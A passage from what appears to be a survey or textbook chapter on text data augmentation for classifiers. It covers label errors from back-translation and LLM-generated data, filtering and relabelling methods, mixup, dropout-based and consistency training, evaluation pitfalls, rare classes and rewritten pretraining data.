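Labels on single words are harder to keep, especially in languages that the models handle badly. In *When Does Data Augmentation Help?*, Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra (2026) wanted more training sentences for name tagging and part-of-speech tagging in Hausa, which has about 58 million speakers, and Fongbe, which has about 2.3 million, mainly in Benin.

Researchers back-translated sentences through English with NLLB-200, a multilingual translation model. Because back-translation can change the number and order of words, they transferred each tag according to its position. In a sample they read, tags were misaligned in about 15% of the name-tagging examples and 10% of the part-of-speech examples. Misalignment can do more harm in name tagging, where the boundaries of a name have to be exact.

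They also had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, write new sentences complete with tags, after showing it five real examples. These are not rewordings, so the model had to supply the labels as well as the text. Adjovi and colleagues inspected 50 Fongbe sentences for name tagging and found three recurring errors:

- About 30% had inconsistent tags, such as a word marked as the continuation of a place name when no place name had begun.
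- About 60% had missing or misplaced tone marks on names. Tone marks distinguish words in Fongbe, where "kɔ́" means "harvest" and "kɔ̀" means "build".
- About 25% contained names that do not follow Fongbe conventions.

In 50 sentences for part-of-speech tagging, tone errors were almost as common, at about 55%, but a reader familiar with Fongbe judged more than 80% of the tags plausible. A reader can usually still identify a noun with the wrong tone mark by its place in the sentence. For Hausa name tagging, the model produced only about two usable examples, although earlier evaluations had found that language models handle Hausa much better than Fongbe.

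## What can be done when the label may have changed?

A program that rewrites a text and copies its label will sometimes mislabel the new text, and engineers usually don't know which labels are wrong. They can discard doubtful texts, relabel the new texts, or blend two texts and calculate a label for the result. They can also add noise to the network instead of changing the words, or train the model to give the same answer to a text and its altered copy.

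Longer training does not repair the damage from wrong labels. Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Understanding Data Augmentation under Label Noise*, consider a model trained for K steps on partly mislabelled data. For loss functions of a simple, bowl-like shape, the gap between its loss and the best possible loss on correct labels is at most of the order of

1/√K + ησΔ,

where η is the share of wrong labels, Δ is the average distance between the given and the correct label, and σ is how fast the loss can change with the model's answer. Training longer shrinks only the first term. Halving the share of wrong labels halves the second.

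As with biased mirror flips, the harm from changed labels matters more as the original dataset grows. Xu and colleagues show that training on n original examples leaves an error of the order of log(n)/n, while the error from training on altered data depends on the square of the largest gap between the new and the correct labels. The tolerable gap is therefore about seven times smaller with 10,000 originals than with 100. They propose an easy remedy: train on the altered data first and finish on the originals alone.

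### Discarding doubtful texts

Anaby-Tavor, Carmeli and colleagues (2019), in *Do Not Have Enough Data?*, filtered new texts with the classifier they wanted to improve. Starting from as few as five labelled sentences per class, they took these steps:

1. They trained a classifier on the sentences.
2. They trained GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, on the same sentences, each with its label in front.
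3. They gave GPT-2 a label and had it write new sentences for that class, ten times as many as they needed.
4. They kept a sentence only if the classifier gave it the intended label, and chose those with the highest confidence.
5. They trained a new classifier on the originals and the remaining new sentences.

Anaby-Tavor and colleagues' method raised BERT's accuracy from 53.3% to 75.7% on requests to an airline information service, compared with 62.8% for EDA's random edits. On customer-service requests in 87 classes, it raised accuracy only from 67.2% to 68.6%. The researchers think the airline gain was so large because most of those requests belong to one class, and their method could write extra sentences for the rare classes.

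The filter is circular because its classifier learned from the same few sentences that it is supposed to extend. Suppose GPT-2 writes 1,000 film reviews, 200 of them with the wrong label, and the classifier labels four reviews in five correctly. If its mistakes are unrelated to GPT-2's, it accepts 640 of the 800 correctly labeled reviews and 40 of the 200 mislabeled ones, which cuts the share of wrong labels from 20% to 6%. But a classifier that ignores "not" will accept "This is not a good film" as positive. If it shares enough of GPT-2's mistakes to accept half of the mislabeled reviews, 14% of the remaining labels are wrong. In both cases, it also rejects the 160 correctly labeled reviews that it misjudges, which could have improved it most as training data.

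Repeating the procedure could make this worse. Anaby-Tavor and colleagues warn of "data drifting", in which biased synthetic sentences come to dominate the training data.

A large language model can do the filtering instead. *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models* (2025) describes keeping only texts for which a strong model, or the model that wrote them, predicts the intended label with high confidence. This favours obvious examples over hedged and mixed ones. The model that judges the texts can also make the same mistakes as the model that wrote them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models as judges of other models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted a wrong answer whenever it would have given the same one. It overrated models from its own company the most. Using a judge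 from another company should help, and people can check a sample to estimate how many mistakes remain.

Schindler and Ruz (2026), in *Geometric Filtering of LLM-Generated Samples for Few-Shot Text Classification*, filter generated texts by distance instead of asking for a label. A language model writes three times as many texts as they need, and they keep those that a sentence encoder places closest to real examples of the intended class. Compared with no augmentation, the filtered texts raised classifiers' average F1 by 1.75 points. F1 combines the share of a class's members that a classifier finds with the share of its predictions for that class that are correct.

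Much of that gain probably came from the new texts rather than the filter. In a related test, using all the candidates beat a standard baseline by 2.22 points and using only the best half beat it by 2.74, so selection added about half a point. In name tagging, unfiltered texts raised the score by 8.40 points, and the filter added another 0.86, which could be due to chance. With 77 classes, the method lowered the score by about one point, because classes that lie close together are hard to separate by distance. Schindler and Ruz also acknowledge a possible circularity, since their classifiers used the same encoder as the filter. Distance also has the weakness that Chiang and Lee found in similarity scores, which are about as high for antonyms as for synonyms.

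A useful filter should at least beat removing the same number of texts at random. Shevchenko and Bruches (2026), in *Data Filtering Methods for Training Language Models*, made this comparison on three Russian datasets, using two automatic methods for finding mislabelled examples. Both methods beat random removal on every dataset. On the large datasets with few errors, however, filtering was no better than keeping everything, while one method gave a significant gain on a small dataset with many errors. These errors did not come from augmentation, but an engineer could run the same check on augmented texts.

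### A filter with a guarantee

Filters need a threshold, such as a minimum score, which engineers often choose by trial and error. *Filtering with Confidence* (Wu, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) instead sets it with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses a small checked sample to limit how often a procedure fails.

The method needs one score that the engineer trusts but is hard to obtain, and another that is easy to obtain but less reliable. The engineer keeps only the texts whose easy score is above a threshold. Suppose five new versions of a text have easy scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and the versions at 0.8 and 0.3 are bad according to the trusted score. If the engineer allows no bad versions among those kept, the threshold has to be just above 0.8, which keeps only one version. If the engineer allows one, the threshold can fall to just above 0.3, which keeps four.

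In the simplest form of the method, the engineer works out this threshold for 99 texts, sorts the results from lowest to highest, and uses the 90th for all other texts. A new text also has a threshold that would be strict enough for it, but nobody knows it without the expensive score. If the new text comes from the same source as the 99, its threshold is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places when sorted with theirs, so the chance that the 90th is strict enough is at least 90%.

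Wu and colleagues refine this by giving each text its own threshold, based mainly on similar texts in the checked sample. Their guarantee has the form

P(at most ρ bad versions kept for this text) ≈ 1 − α,

where the engineer chooses the allowance ρ and the failure rate α. The probability refers to texts similar to the one in question, and it can miss 1 − α by an amount that the engineer can estimate.

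The guarantee rests on three assumptions. The checked texts and the rest must be independent draws from the same source, so the guarantee doesn't cover hotel reviews if the threshold was set on film reviews. Keeping more versions must never lower the measured harm, which is true of a simple count of bad versions. The trusted score must also be right. Even then, the guarantee applies to each source text separately, so with α = 0.1 and 10,000 source texts, about 1,000 may still have more bad versions than the engineer allowed. It also doesn't ensure that anything useful remains, because a filter that rejects every version satisfies it.

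Wu and colleagues tested the method on 853 descriptions of symptoms, each labelled with one of 22 diagnoses. GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, wrote five extensions of each description. Two Google models scored them, Gemini 2.5 Pro as the trusted scorer and Gemini 2.5 Flash as the cheap one. The guarantee therefore limits how often the filter disagrees with Gemini 2.5 Pro, not how often a diagnosis is wrong. If both models make the same mistake, the procedure cannot detect it.

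The filter improved classifiers by up to 3 points compared with no augmentation on this task and two others, sorting research abstracts by topic and tweets by emotion. Adding unfiltered texts helped with the diagnoses but not with the abstracts or tweets. The largest reported gain, 40 points, was on tables of numbers.

### Giving the new text a new label

Filtering throws away texts that may be perfectly good apart from their labels. A program can instead keep the text and have a stronger model label it. "The movie is rarely annoying", a possible back-translation of a positive review, is faint praise. The model might give it a soft label, such as 0.7 for "positive" and 0.3 for "negative". If p is the probability that the classifier gives to "positive", its loss is

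−0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p),

which is lowest at p = 0.7. With the copied label, the loss would be −ln p, and training would push p towards 1.

A model that examines the altered example can move the probability to the right class, such as from 6 to 9 for an upside-down 6, whereas label smoothing cannot move it this way.

Bayer and colleagues describe a method in which the language model that writes new texts also calculates the label probabilities. The method improved several kinds of text classification. Several models can also vote on a label. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes a project in which three language models labelled texts for media bias by majority vote, producing 48,330 labels. Classifiers trained on these labels matched classifiers trained on human labels, and on several measures they beat the individual models that had voted. Voting can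 correct a mistake that only one model makes, but not one that all three make.

The quality of a new label depends on the accuracy of the model that supplies it. When Anaby-Tavor and colleagues replaced GPT-2's intended labels with ones from their small classifier, BERT's accuracy on the airline requests fell from 75.7% to 73.2%, and an older type of classifier fell from 56.5% to 47.2%. *ARHN* (2026) covers relabelling for search engines, whose training data include passages wrongly marked as not answering a query. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, changed an average of 3.1 passages per query to "answers the query", while the larger Qwen3-32B changed 1.6. This fits with the smaller model making more mistakes, such as accepting passages that are only partly relevant.

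Even a strong model may not follow a dataset's labelling conventions. The judge Wang and colleagues used gave a different label from the dataset's on one in three unaltered questions, so relabelling those questions would have changed a third of the labels the final classifier had to learn. Giving the model definitions of the labels and some examples would probably reduce the disagreement.

### Blending two examples

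Mixup, which comes from image classification, assumes that the label changes in proportion to the input. It draws a number λ between 0 and 1 and blends two examples and their labels:

x̃ = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂

ỹ = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂

For images, x₁ and x₂ are lists of pixel values. Nobody can average the words "superb" and "dull", so text versions usually blend the lists of numbers that represent the texts inside a network. Suppose a network represents a positive review as (0.8, −0.4) and a negative one as (−0.4, 1.2), and λ is 0.75. The blend is

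0.75 × (0.8, −0.4) + 0.25 × (−0.4, 1.2) = (0.5, 0.0),

and its label is 0.75 "positive" and 0.25 "negative". The network carries on from the blended numbers, and training compares its answer with the blended label.

The survey of text augmentation by Chen and colleagues lists several variants of mixup. MixText blends two training texts at a layer inside the network. Other methods blend a text with an altered copy of itself or with its nearest neighbours. The survey also tested a simple version on BERT with ten labelled examples per class. Accuracy on news topics was 80.0% with mixup and 78.8% without. On medical abstracts, it fell from 63.7% without mixup to 51.4% with it. On grammaticality, where a score of 0 means guessing and 100 is perfect, the score fell from 12.9 to 4.0. Results varied between the three runs, by up to 19 points for the medical abstracts, so only a large effect would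 show up clearly. In Schindler and Ruz's tests, mixup scored 0.65 points below no augmentation.

Mixup's blended label is a convention, since nobody can read the blend and say whether a quarter of it is negative. The convention is especially odd for grammaticality, because one wrong verb makes a whole sentence unacceptable, and it isn't clear what three quarters of a correct sentence plus one quarter of a faulty one would be. Mixup also carries any wrong labels in the two source examples over into the blend.

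*LM-mixup* (Deng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) trains a small language model to read several poor examples on the same topic, each an instruction with an answer, and write one better example, without blending any numbers. The model was trained on 144,884 examples based on Wikipedia, first by imitation and then with rewards for quality, similarity to a reference answer and correct format. Other language models trained on about 10,000 examples, a mix of its output and the best original data, did as well as or better than models trained on the full 300,000. Because the 10,000 included good originals, the result does not show how much the rewritten examples contributed. The method also has no rule for determining the new answer, so an engineer has to check it like any other machine-written text.

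### Disturbing the network instead of the text

The safest way to preserve a text's label is to leave the text unchanged. *SimCSE* (Gao, Yao and Chen, 2021) does this and relies on dropout for variation. When the same sentence goes through the network twice, dropout switches off different units each time, so the network produces two slightly different lists of numbers.

They used these pairs to train a sentence encoder, which should place sentences with similar meanings close together. For each sentence in a batch, the encoder has to pick out the sentence's own second version from among the second versions of all the others. The loss for sentence i is

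−ln( e^(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ e^(sᵢⱼ/τ) ),

where sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between the first version of sentence i and the second version of sentence j, and τ is a fixed setting. Suppose τ is 0.5 and a sentence has a similarity of 0.9 to its own second version and of 0.3 and 0.1 to two others. The fraction is then 0.67 and the loss is 0.41. Training lowers the loss by pulling the matching pair together and pushing the others away.

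Gao and colleagues compared this with changing the words of the second version. The score measures how closely the encoder's ranking of sentence pairs by similarity matches people's ranking, and 100 is perfect agreement.

| Change to the second version | Score |
|---|---|
| None, apart from dropout | 82.5 |
| Cut 10% of the sentence | 77.8 |
| Replaced one word with a synonym | 77.4 |
| Deleted one word | 75.9 |
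| Had BERT replace 15% of the words | 62.2 |

Every row used dropout, so the word edits made the encoder worse. One likely reason is that some edits change the meaning. If a program deletes "not", the encoder learns to treat a sentence and its negation as similar. That is probably not the only reason, because Gao and colleagues found that an encoder trained with deleted words still placed matching pairs close together but was worse at spreading different sentences apart. Training on 5 million pairs of back-translated sentences scored 78.7, which was also worse than dropout.

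Dropout gives text something like a parametric transformation, because the share of units to switch off can be adjusted and applied to any sentence. The score was 71.1 with no dropout, 82.5 with 10% and 71.0 with 50%. It was 43.6 when the same units were off both times, which made the two versions identical.

Because the wording never varies, this training does not teach the encoder that "film" and "movie" are alike. The encoder has to learn this in pretraining, and Gao and colleagues found that starting from a pretrained model was crucial. *ESimCSE* (2021) points out that the two versions also always have the same length, which the encoder can detect from its inputs and use to tell which sentences match. The paper proposes repeating some words in one version, which disturbs the meaning less than inserting or deleting random ones.

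### Training for agreement

A model can also learn from altered texts that have no label. In Unsupervised Data Augmentation, Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*, combine a few labelled texts with many unlabelled ones. The program alters each unlabelled text x to make a copy x̂, usually by back-translation, and trains the model to give the copy the same answer as the original. The total loss is

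loss on labelled texts + λ × average of CE(p(y | x), p(y | x̂)),

where λ sets the weight of the second part and CE is the cross-entropy, which measures how badly the second set of probabilities matches the first. If the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 for the original and 0.6 for the copy, the cross-entropy is −0.9 ln 0.6 − 0.1 ln 0.4 = 0.55. It would be 0.33 if both were 0.9. The program holds the answer for the original fixed, so training moves only the answer for the copy.

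Trained on just 20 labelled film reviews, the large version of BERT misclassified 11.72% of test reviews. Agreement training cut this to 4.78%, close to the 4.51% that the same model reached with 25,000 labelled reviews. Adding extra pretraining on unlabelled reviews lowered it to 4.20%. Agreement training helped much less on the harder task of predicting one of five star ratings. After the same extra pretraining, it cut the error only from 32.39% to 32.08%.

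The method needs no label for x, but it still assumes that x and x̂ have the same one. Xie and colleagues write this assumption as f*(x) = f*(x̂), where f* is the perfect classifier. This is the definition of a label-preserving transformation. If the program turns "The film is not good" into "The film is now good" and the model rates the original as negative, training pushes the copy towards "negative" too. This has the same effect as copying a wrong label, except that the label is the model's own guess. Xie and colleagues ignore texts for which the model is unsure of its answer, but they check its confidence only on the original.

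Their theory shows why the assumption matters. It treats two texts as connected if the program can turn one into the other, directly or through a chain of other texts. If connected texts always share a label, one labelled example determines the label of its whole group. With 20 equally common groups and five labelled examples, a new text has a 77% chance of falling in a group without a label. If a better transformation merges the texts into two equally common groups, the chance falls to 3%. But even a few wrong connections can merge groups with different labels. Three WordNet substitutions turn "They back the government" into "They resist the government", so a label for supporters could spread to opponents.

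The choice of transformation therefore still depends on the task. For topic classification, Xie and colleagues replaced only words that reveal little about the topic. *Unsupervised Data Augmentation with Naive Augmentation and without Unlabeled Data* (2020) tested the method on other tasks, including one on scientific text. On that task, back-translation lowered the F1 score by 7.5 points compared with ordinary training, perhaps because the translation models were not trained on scientific writing. Replacing random words raised it by 6 points.

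## Does text augmentation improve classifiers?

Text augmentation helps small networks trained from scratch on a few hundred labelled texts. It helps pretrained models much less, and some of the gains researchers have credited to augmentation probably come from longer training.

### Networks without pretraining

Wei and Zou tested EDA's random edits on five tasks, including film reviews, customer reviews and questions. They trained a recurrent and a convolutional network on each task and averaged the results over five runs.

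| Training examples | Accuracy without EDA | Accuracy with EDA |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 76.9% | 79.9% |
| 2,000 | 84.6% | 85.4% |
| 5,000 | 86.9% | 87.8% |
| All | 87.8% | 88.6% |

EDA removed about one error in eight with 500 examples, but only one in fifteen with all the data. We would expect this if the edits mainly reduce overfitting. Each of the four operations helped on its own. Insertion was the least sensitive to the number of edits, possibly because it leaves every original word in place.

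Random edits did worse on a task that depends on exact meaning. Wang (2022), in *Random Text Perturbations Work, but not Always*, trained three small networks to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. With 5,000 pairs of Chinese questions, the edits lowered average accuracy from 59.6% to 58.9%. With all 238,766 pairs, they raised it from 73.8% to 75.9%. In English, they lowered accuracy from 65.4% to 63.4% with 10,000 pairs and raised it only with about 150,000 or more.

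This is the opposite of what Wei and Zou found. It also conflicts with the biased mirror flips, where an imperfect transformation became harmful as the data grew. Wang suggests that wrongly labelled pairs mislead a network trained on few examples, while a network trained on many can learn to compensate for them. However, all the networks trained for three epochs (passes through the training data), so the ones with augmented data also took more training steps. This makes the gains on the large datasets hard to interpret.

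### Pretrained models

Wei and Zou warned that EDA might add little to pretrained models, as Sam Shleifer had found for one of them in 2019. Longpre and colleagues tested this by applying EDA and back-translation to six datasets, using BERT and two later models, XLNet and RoBERTa. For each combination, they tried 30 random choices of settings, such as the learning rate, then ran the best one 20 times. The table shows the accuracy gain, in percentage points, from the better of the two methods.

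| Training examples | BERT | XLNet | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | +1.13 | +0.56 | −0.14 |
| 1,000 | +1.23 | +0.02 | −0.04 |
| 2,000 | +0.82 | +0.22 | +0.02 |
| 3,000 | +0.78 | −0.02 | +0.27 |
| All | +0.61 | −0.01 | +0.03 |

Even these figures overstate the benefit of augmentation, because they use the better of two methods, which gave augmentation twice as many attempts as the model without it. BERT's average gain would also be well below one point without the entailment dataset, where it gained more than 2%. For RoBERTa, training without augmentation was significantly better in 28% of comparisons.

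Longpre and colleagues think that pretraining supplies the same variety as augmentation. If "superb" appears in the training reviews and "excellent" does not, a network without pretraining has no information that the two words are similar. A copy with "excellent" in place of "superb" adds that information. A pretrained model has already been trained on many sentences containing each word. This would explain why BERT, which had the least pretraining of the three models, gained the most.

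They looked for evidence in film reviews that a recurrent network classified correctly only after augmentation but RoBERTa classified correctly without it. These reviews had unusual wording, such as "wishy-washy". A set of 100 of them contained 206 words that appeared in no other reviews, compared with an average of 116 for 100 reviews chosen at random. Augmentation and pretraining therefore seem to help with the same kind of text, although this does not prove that they work in the same way. On this view, augmentation should still help a pretrained model if it supplies wording that was absent from the pretraining data.

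The survey by Chen and colleagues tested BERT with only ten labelled examples per class, where augmentation should help most. No method was best on every task, and some lowered accuracy. Replacing random words did best on three of four topic datasets, but by only 1.2 to 2.7 points, less than the variation between runs.

### Adding exact copies

Augmentation also changes how long a model trains. Each training step updates the model using one batch of examples. With batches of 32, a dataset of 10 texts gives one step per epoch and a dataset of 100 gives four. A model trained for a fixed number of epochs therefore takes more steps on a larger dataset, even if the added texts are copies.

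Piedboeuf and Langlais (2024), in *On Evaluation Protocols for Data Augmentation in a Limited Data Scenario*, tested whether this explains the benefits of augmentation. They first repeated the unaugmented BERT runs of earlier studies, but stopped training only after 50 epochs without improvement on held-out texts, tuned the learning rate, and used label smoothing where it helped. Accuracy rose from 52.9% to 60.6% on film reviews and from 79.4% to 91.6% on questions. On tasks from one of their own earlier studies, the improvement was smaller, between 0 and 3.5 points.

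They then trained BERT on 10 or 20 examples from each of five tasks and compared several ways of enlarging the data, including a control that only copied the original texts. The table gives averages over the five tasks and 15 runs, using accuracy for two-class tasks and F1 for the others.

| Training data | 10 examples | 20 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 51.1 | 56.6 |
| Plus exact copies | 51.0 | 57.6 |
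| Plus EDA's random edits | 50.9 | 57.8 |
| Plus back-translations | 48.8 | 57.4 |
| Plus GPT-3.5's paraphrases | 51.7 | 55.9 |
| Plus new examples by GPT-3.5, given a description of the task | 57.3 | 59.2 |
| Plus new examples by GPT-3.5, also given three real ones | 60.7 | 61.5 |
| Plus real extra examples | 66.1 | 70.7 |

Altering the texts was no better than copying them, and neither helped much once the model without augmentation had trained for long enough. New examples did help. The best set generated by GPT-3.5 gave about two thirds of the gain from extra real data when starting from 10 real examples, and about one third when starting from 20.

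The benefit of new examples depended on how well GPT-3.5 understood the task. On film reviews, they raised accuracy from 62.4% to 87.7%, more than the 82.3% that real extra reviews gave. On ironic tweets, they lowered it from 54.1% to 49.2%. For the label "non-ironic", GPT-3.5 wrote an ironic tweet about loving it when a phone battery dies during an important call. Its paraphrases could keep the intended meaning but lose the irony that the label records, as when it turned "Work should be fun today", followed by an unamused face, into "Today at work is expected to be unenjoyable".

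Copying did help when training was short. Many studies train on a handful of texts but use hundreds of others as validation data to decide when to stop training. Piedboeuf and Langlais moved these texts into the training set and trained for only four to eight epochs. The average score was 75.8 without augmentation, 78.6 with exact copies, 77.8 with EDA and 75.9 with back-translation. Even new examples from GPT-3.5 did worse than copies. Only extra real data did better, at 82.4.

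Other large gains may have the same cause. Shi and colleagues nearly doubled topic accuracy on a small set of news sentences just by adding shuffled copies, but accuracy without them was so low that the model had probably not trained for long enough.

Piedboeuf and Langlais tested only BERT, on short English texts with classes of equal size. Their results do not rule out gains for networks without pretraining, which have more to learn from altered wording, or for datasets with rare classes.

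### Is it worth paying for paraphrases?

Cegin, Simko and Brusilovsky (2024), in *LLMs vs Established Text Augmentation Techniques for Classification*, trained classifiers 267,300 times to find out when a large language model's paraphrases are worth their cost. They used six datasets, with 5 to 100 real examples per label and up to 15 new texts for each example. The classifiers were BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The study compared paraphrases by GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 with the most effective cheap method, which inserts BERT-predicted words at random places in a sentence.

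The published counts of comparisons without a significant difference seem to be double the correct values, because halving them makes the totals agree for all three classifiers. The results below include this correction and are for training that adjusted all of a classifier's parameters.

| Classifier | Paraphrases better | No significant difference | Word insertion better |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 101 | 119 | 8 |
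| DistilBERT | 90 | 128 | 10 |
| RoBERTa | 51 | 152 | 25 |

The paraphrases were better in about a third of cases and equivalent in most of the rest. They helped most with 5 to 20 real examples per label, where their relative gain in accuracy over word insertion was 2% to 11%. With 30 or more examples, the gain fell to 0.5% to 4%. The advantage was also smallest for RoBERTa, the most accurate classifier in about 80% of cases.

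Making 15 new texts for each of 100 examples per label took 70 minutes and cost about $5 with a large language model, compared with 40 minutes and about $0.30 with word insertion. Cegin and colleagues conclude that language models are worth the cost only when labelled examples are very scarce. That is sensible for someone who augments many datasets, but for a single dataset, labelling more texts would probably cost much more than $5. The table compares the two methods only with each other, so it does not show whether either is better than copying.

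### Safer texts can be less useful

Cegin and colleagues also checked a tenth of the new texts by hand to see whether each was a true paraphrase that kept the original label. All of the language models' paraphrases passed, as did 98% to 99% of the back-translations and 95% to 97% of the texts with inserted or replaced words. Yet among the methods that need little computation, word insertion was best in 56% of cases and back-translation in only 26%.

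Back-translation was safe mainly because it changed so little. About 80% of its outputs were duplicates, so 100 back-translations contained only about 20 new wordings. If the duplicates were copies of the originals, their labels still applied, and the one or two faulty texts in every 100 must have been among those 20. In that case, 5% to 10% of the new wordings were faulty, a higher rate than for word insertion.

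Augmented text should keep its label and add something new, but these aims conflict, especially for pretrained models. The rewordings least likely to change the label, such as replacing "film" with "movie", are also the ones a pretrained model is most likely to have learned already. The model may learn more from larger changes, but they are more likely to change the label.

Adding labelled data can also make a model worse, as Adjovi and colleagues found for Hausa and Fongbe. They started from a model pretrained on African languages and trained only its final layer. The table gives scores averaged over two runs, with F1 for name tagging and accuracy for part-of-speech tagging.

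| Task | No augmentation | Back-translation | New sentences by Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa names | 85.05 | 84.98 | 84.81 |
| Fongbe names | 84.17 | 84.18 | 82.36 |
| Hausa parts of speech | 91.86 | 92.03 | 91.81 |
| Fongbe parts of speech | 85.42 | 85.07 | 85.75 |

Only the drop of 1.81 points for Fongbe names is clearly larger than chance variation. In the Hausa name task, both methods added two sentences to 5,716, so the changes of 0.07 and 0.24 points show how much scores vary for other reasons. The gains of 0.17 and 0.33 points in part-of-speech tagging are little or no larger.

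Faulty tags probably explain the Fongbe result. Gemini added about 490 sentences to the 4,343 in the name-tagging data, and many of the added sentences had inconsistent tags. The other sentences it wrote for part-of-speech tagging had mostly plausible tags and did no harm, even though they increased that task's training data by about 60%.

### Rare classes

Augmentation may be more useful when some classes are much rarer than others. *Class-Structure Preservation Beats Diversity* (Inoshita, 2026) compared 11 methods on seven English datasets, using 5,000 training texts from each and DistilBERT as the classifier. In one dataset, which sorts Reddit comments into 28 emotions, the most common class had more than 500 times as many training examples as the rarest, which had three.

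Accuracy is misleading for such data, so Inoshita used macro F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores of all the classes. A class's F1 is 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of predictions of that class that are correct and R is the share of the class's members that the classifier finds. Suppose 95 of 100 comments are neutral, five express grief, and a classifier labels them all "neutral". Its accuracy is 95%, but its F1 is 0.97 for "neutral" (P = 0.95, R = 1) and 0 for "grief", so its macro F1 is only 0.49.

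| Training data | Film reviews (2 classes) | News topics (4 classes) | 13 emotions | 28 emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 0.874 | 0.910 | 0.460 | 0.182 |
| Plus real examples again | 0.872 | 0.911 | 0.597 | 0.292 |
| Plus copies with random punctuation | 0.871 | 0.911 | 0.596 | 0.284 |
| Plus EDA's random edits | 0.877 | 0.910 | 0.590 | 0.277 |
| Plus back-translations | 0.876 | 0.913 | 0.595 | 0.277 |
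| Plus paraphrases by Llama 3.1 8B | 0.879 | 0.909 | 0.557 | 0.237 |

On balanced datasets, the choice of method made little difference. On the emotion data, every method in the table helped, and the best one, EmbSMOTE, added no new text. It blends the embeddings of two texts from the same class, much as mixup does, then finds the training text of that class whose embedding is closest to the blend and adds another copy of it. Every added example therefore has a label that a person assigned to that exact wording.

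The second-best method for 28 emotions only inserted punctuation marks at random. Neither method gives a model much new wording, so extra training probably explains much of the gain. All the classifiers trained for three epochs with 32 texts per batch, which is about 470 steps on the original 5,000 texts and about 940 on the augmented sets, which were twice as large. 470 steps might be enough to learn to separate two kinds of film review but far too few to learn 28 emotions. Inoshita did not train a model on exact copies of the original texts or train the unaugmented model for six epochs, either of which would show how much of the gain came from the new texts.

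The language model's texts did worse than the others, which Inoshita attributes to generated texts that do not really belong to their class. Extra steps can't explain the difference, because the runs were equally long. Many of the generated texts also differed in length from the real comments. When the language model received only a class name, its texts were two to four times as long as the originals, and the score for 28 emotions was 0.232.

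Inoshita concludes that a better language model would not close the gap, but one result suggests otherwise. On 28 emotions, the most elaborate generation method scored 0.229 with Llama 3.1 8B. With Qwen3-8B it scored 0.281, not significantly below the 0.292 for repeated real examples. Both models are small, and Inoshita acknowledges that larger ones might change the conclusions.

The methods that reuse or lightly edit real texts did not help the rarest classes. Six emotions, including grief, pride and relief, had an F1 of 0 in every run with these methods. Some of the methods that generate text occasionally reached an F1 between 0.07 and 0.33 on one or more of these classes. Classes with more than 250 examples scored about the same with every method. The differences arose in classes with 20 to 250 examples, which give the model only a little data to learn from.

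When Inoshita reduced the training data for 13 emotions to 500 texts, the elaborate generation method scored highest at 0.079, followed by repeated real examples at 0.074. That difference is much smaller than the variation between runs. Paraphrases scored lowest at 0.047.

### Rewritten text for training language models

Rewriting is now common at an earlier stage, the pretraining of large language models. In pretraining, a model learns to predict each token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. The labels are the tokens of the text itself, so they still match after the text is rewritten. Rewriting can still introduce false statements, however.

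Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, describe synthetic text as a standard component of language model pretraining. One earlier project rewrote two trillion tokens of web text, and their own dataset, FinePhrase, contains 486 billion tokens. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) distinguishes two main kinds of rewriting, one that turns web pages into clear prose like Wikipedia's and one that turns them into questions and answers.

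Niklaus and colleagues tested several kinds of rewriting by training small language models from scratch on 21 billion tokens, half original web text and half text rewritten by a one-billion-parameter model. The scores are averages over 12 benchmarks, out of 100, and are low because the models were small and had little training.

| Training text | Score |
|---|---|
| The web text that they rewrote, unaltered | 11.82 |
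| The best collection of ordinary web text | 13.77 |
| Half rewritten in the style of Wikipedia | 13.14 |
| Half rewritten as tutorials | 14.30 |
| Half rewritten as lists of frequent questions | 14.45 |
| Half rewritten as tables with a question | 14.83 |
| Half rewritten as maths problems with solutions | 15.31 |

Plain restatement improved on its source but not on the best web text. Turning the same material into problems or tables helped more, much as new examples helped BERT more than paraphrases did. Part of this gain may come from practice with the test format, since the 12 benchmarks include maths problems and questions about tables. Using a larger model to write the maths problems did not help, as the version with 27 billion parameters led to a score of 14.76, compared with 15.31 for the one with a billion.

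Rewriting can also make poor text usable. In *From Data to Device* (2026), the developers of a German language model used Qwen3-8B to rewrite 84 billion tokens of web text that they had judged to be of little educational value. The rewrites were in the style of textbooks, children's textbooks or blogs. A model trained only on the rewritten text did about as well as models trained on better original text, and clearly better than one trained on low-quality originals.

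Some developers try to keep the rewritten text faithful to its source. *RePro* (2025) trains the rewriting model with a reward made up of four parts:

reward = λ₁ · (gain in quality) + λ₂ · (similar enough) + λ₃ · (structure kept) + λ₄ · (not too long)

Another language model judges the quality, and each of the last three parts is 1 if the text passes a test and 0 if it fails. The similarity test compares embeddings, so it may miss a small change that reverses the meaning, such as a dropped "not". *REER-PT* (Que, Shi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this risk by keeping the source text unchanged and adding annotations to it. This raised scores on several tests of knowledge and reasoning by up to 2.07 points.

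Random edits also have a new use in pretraining. Developers expect to run short of good text before computing power, so models may have to train on the same text many times, which leads to overfitting. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 150-million-parameter model on 75 million tokens, about a fortieth of the recommended amount. They trained for up to 100 epochs or more and measured the loss on held-out text.

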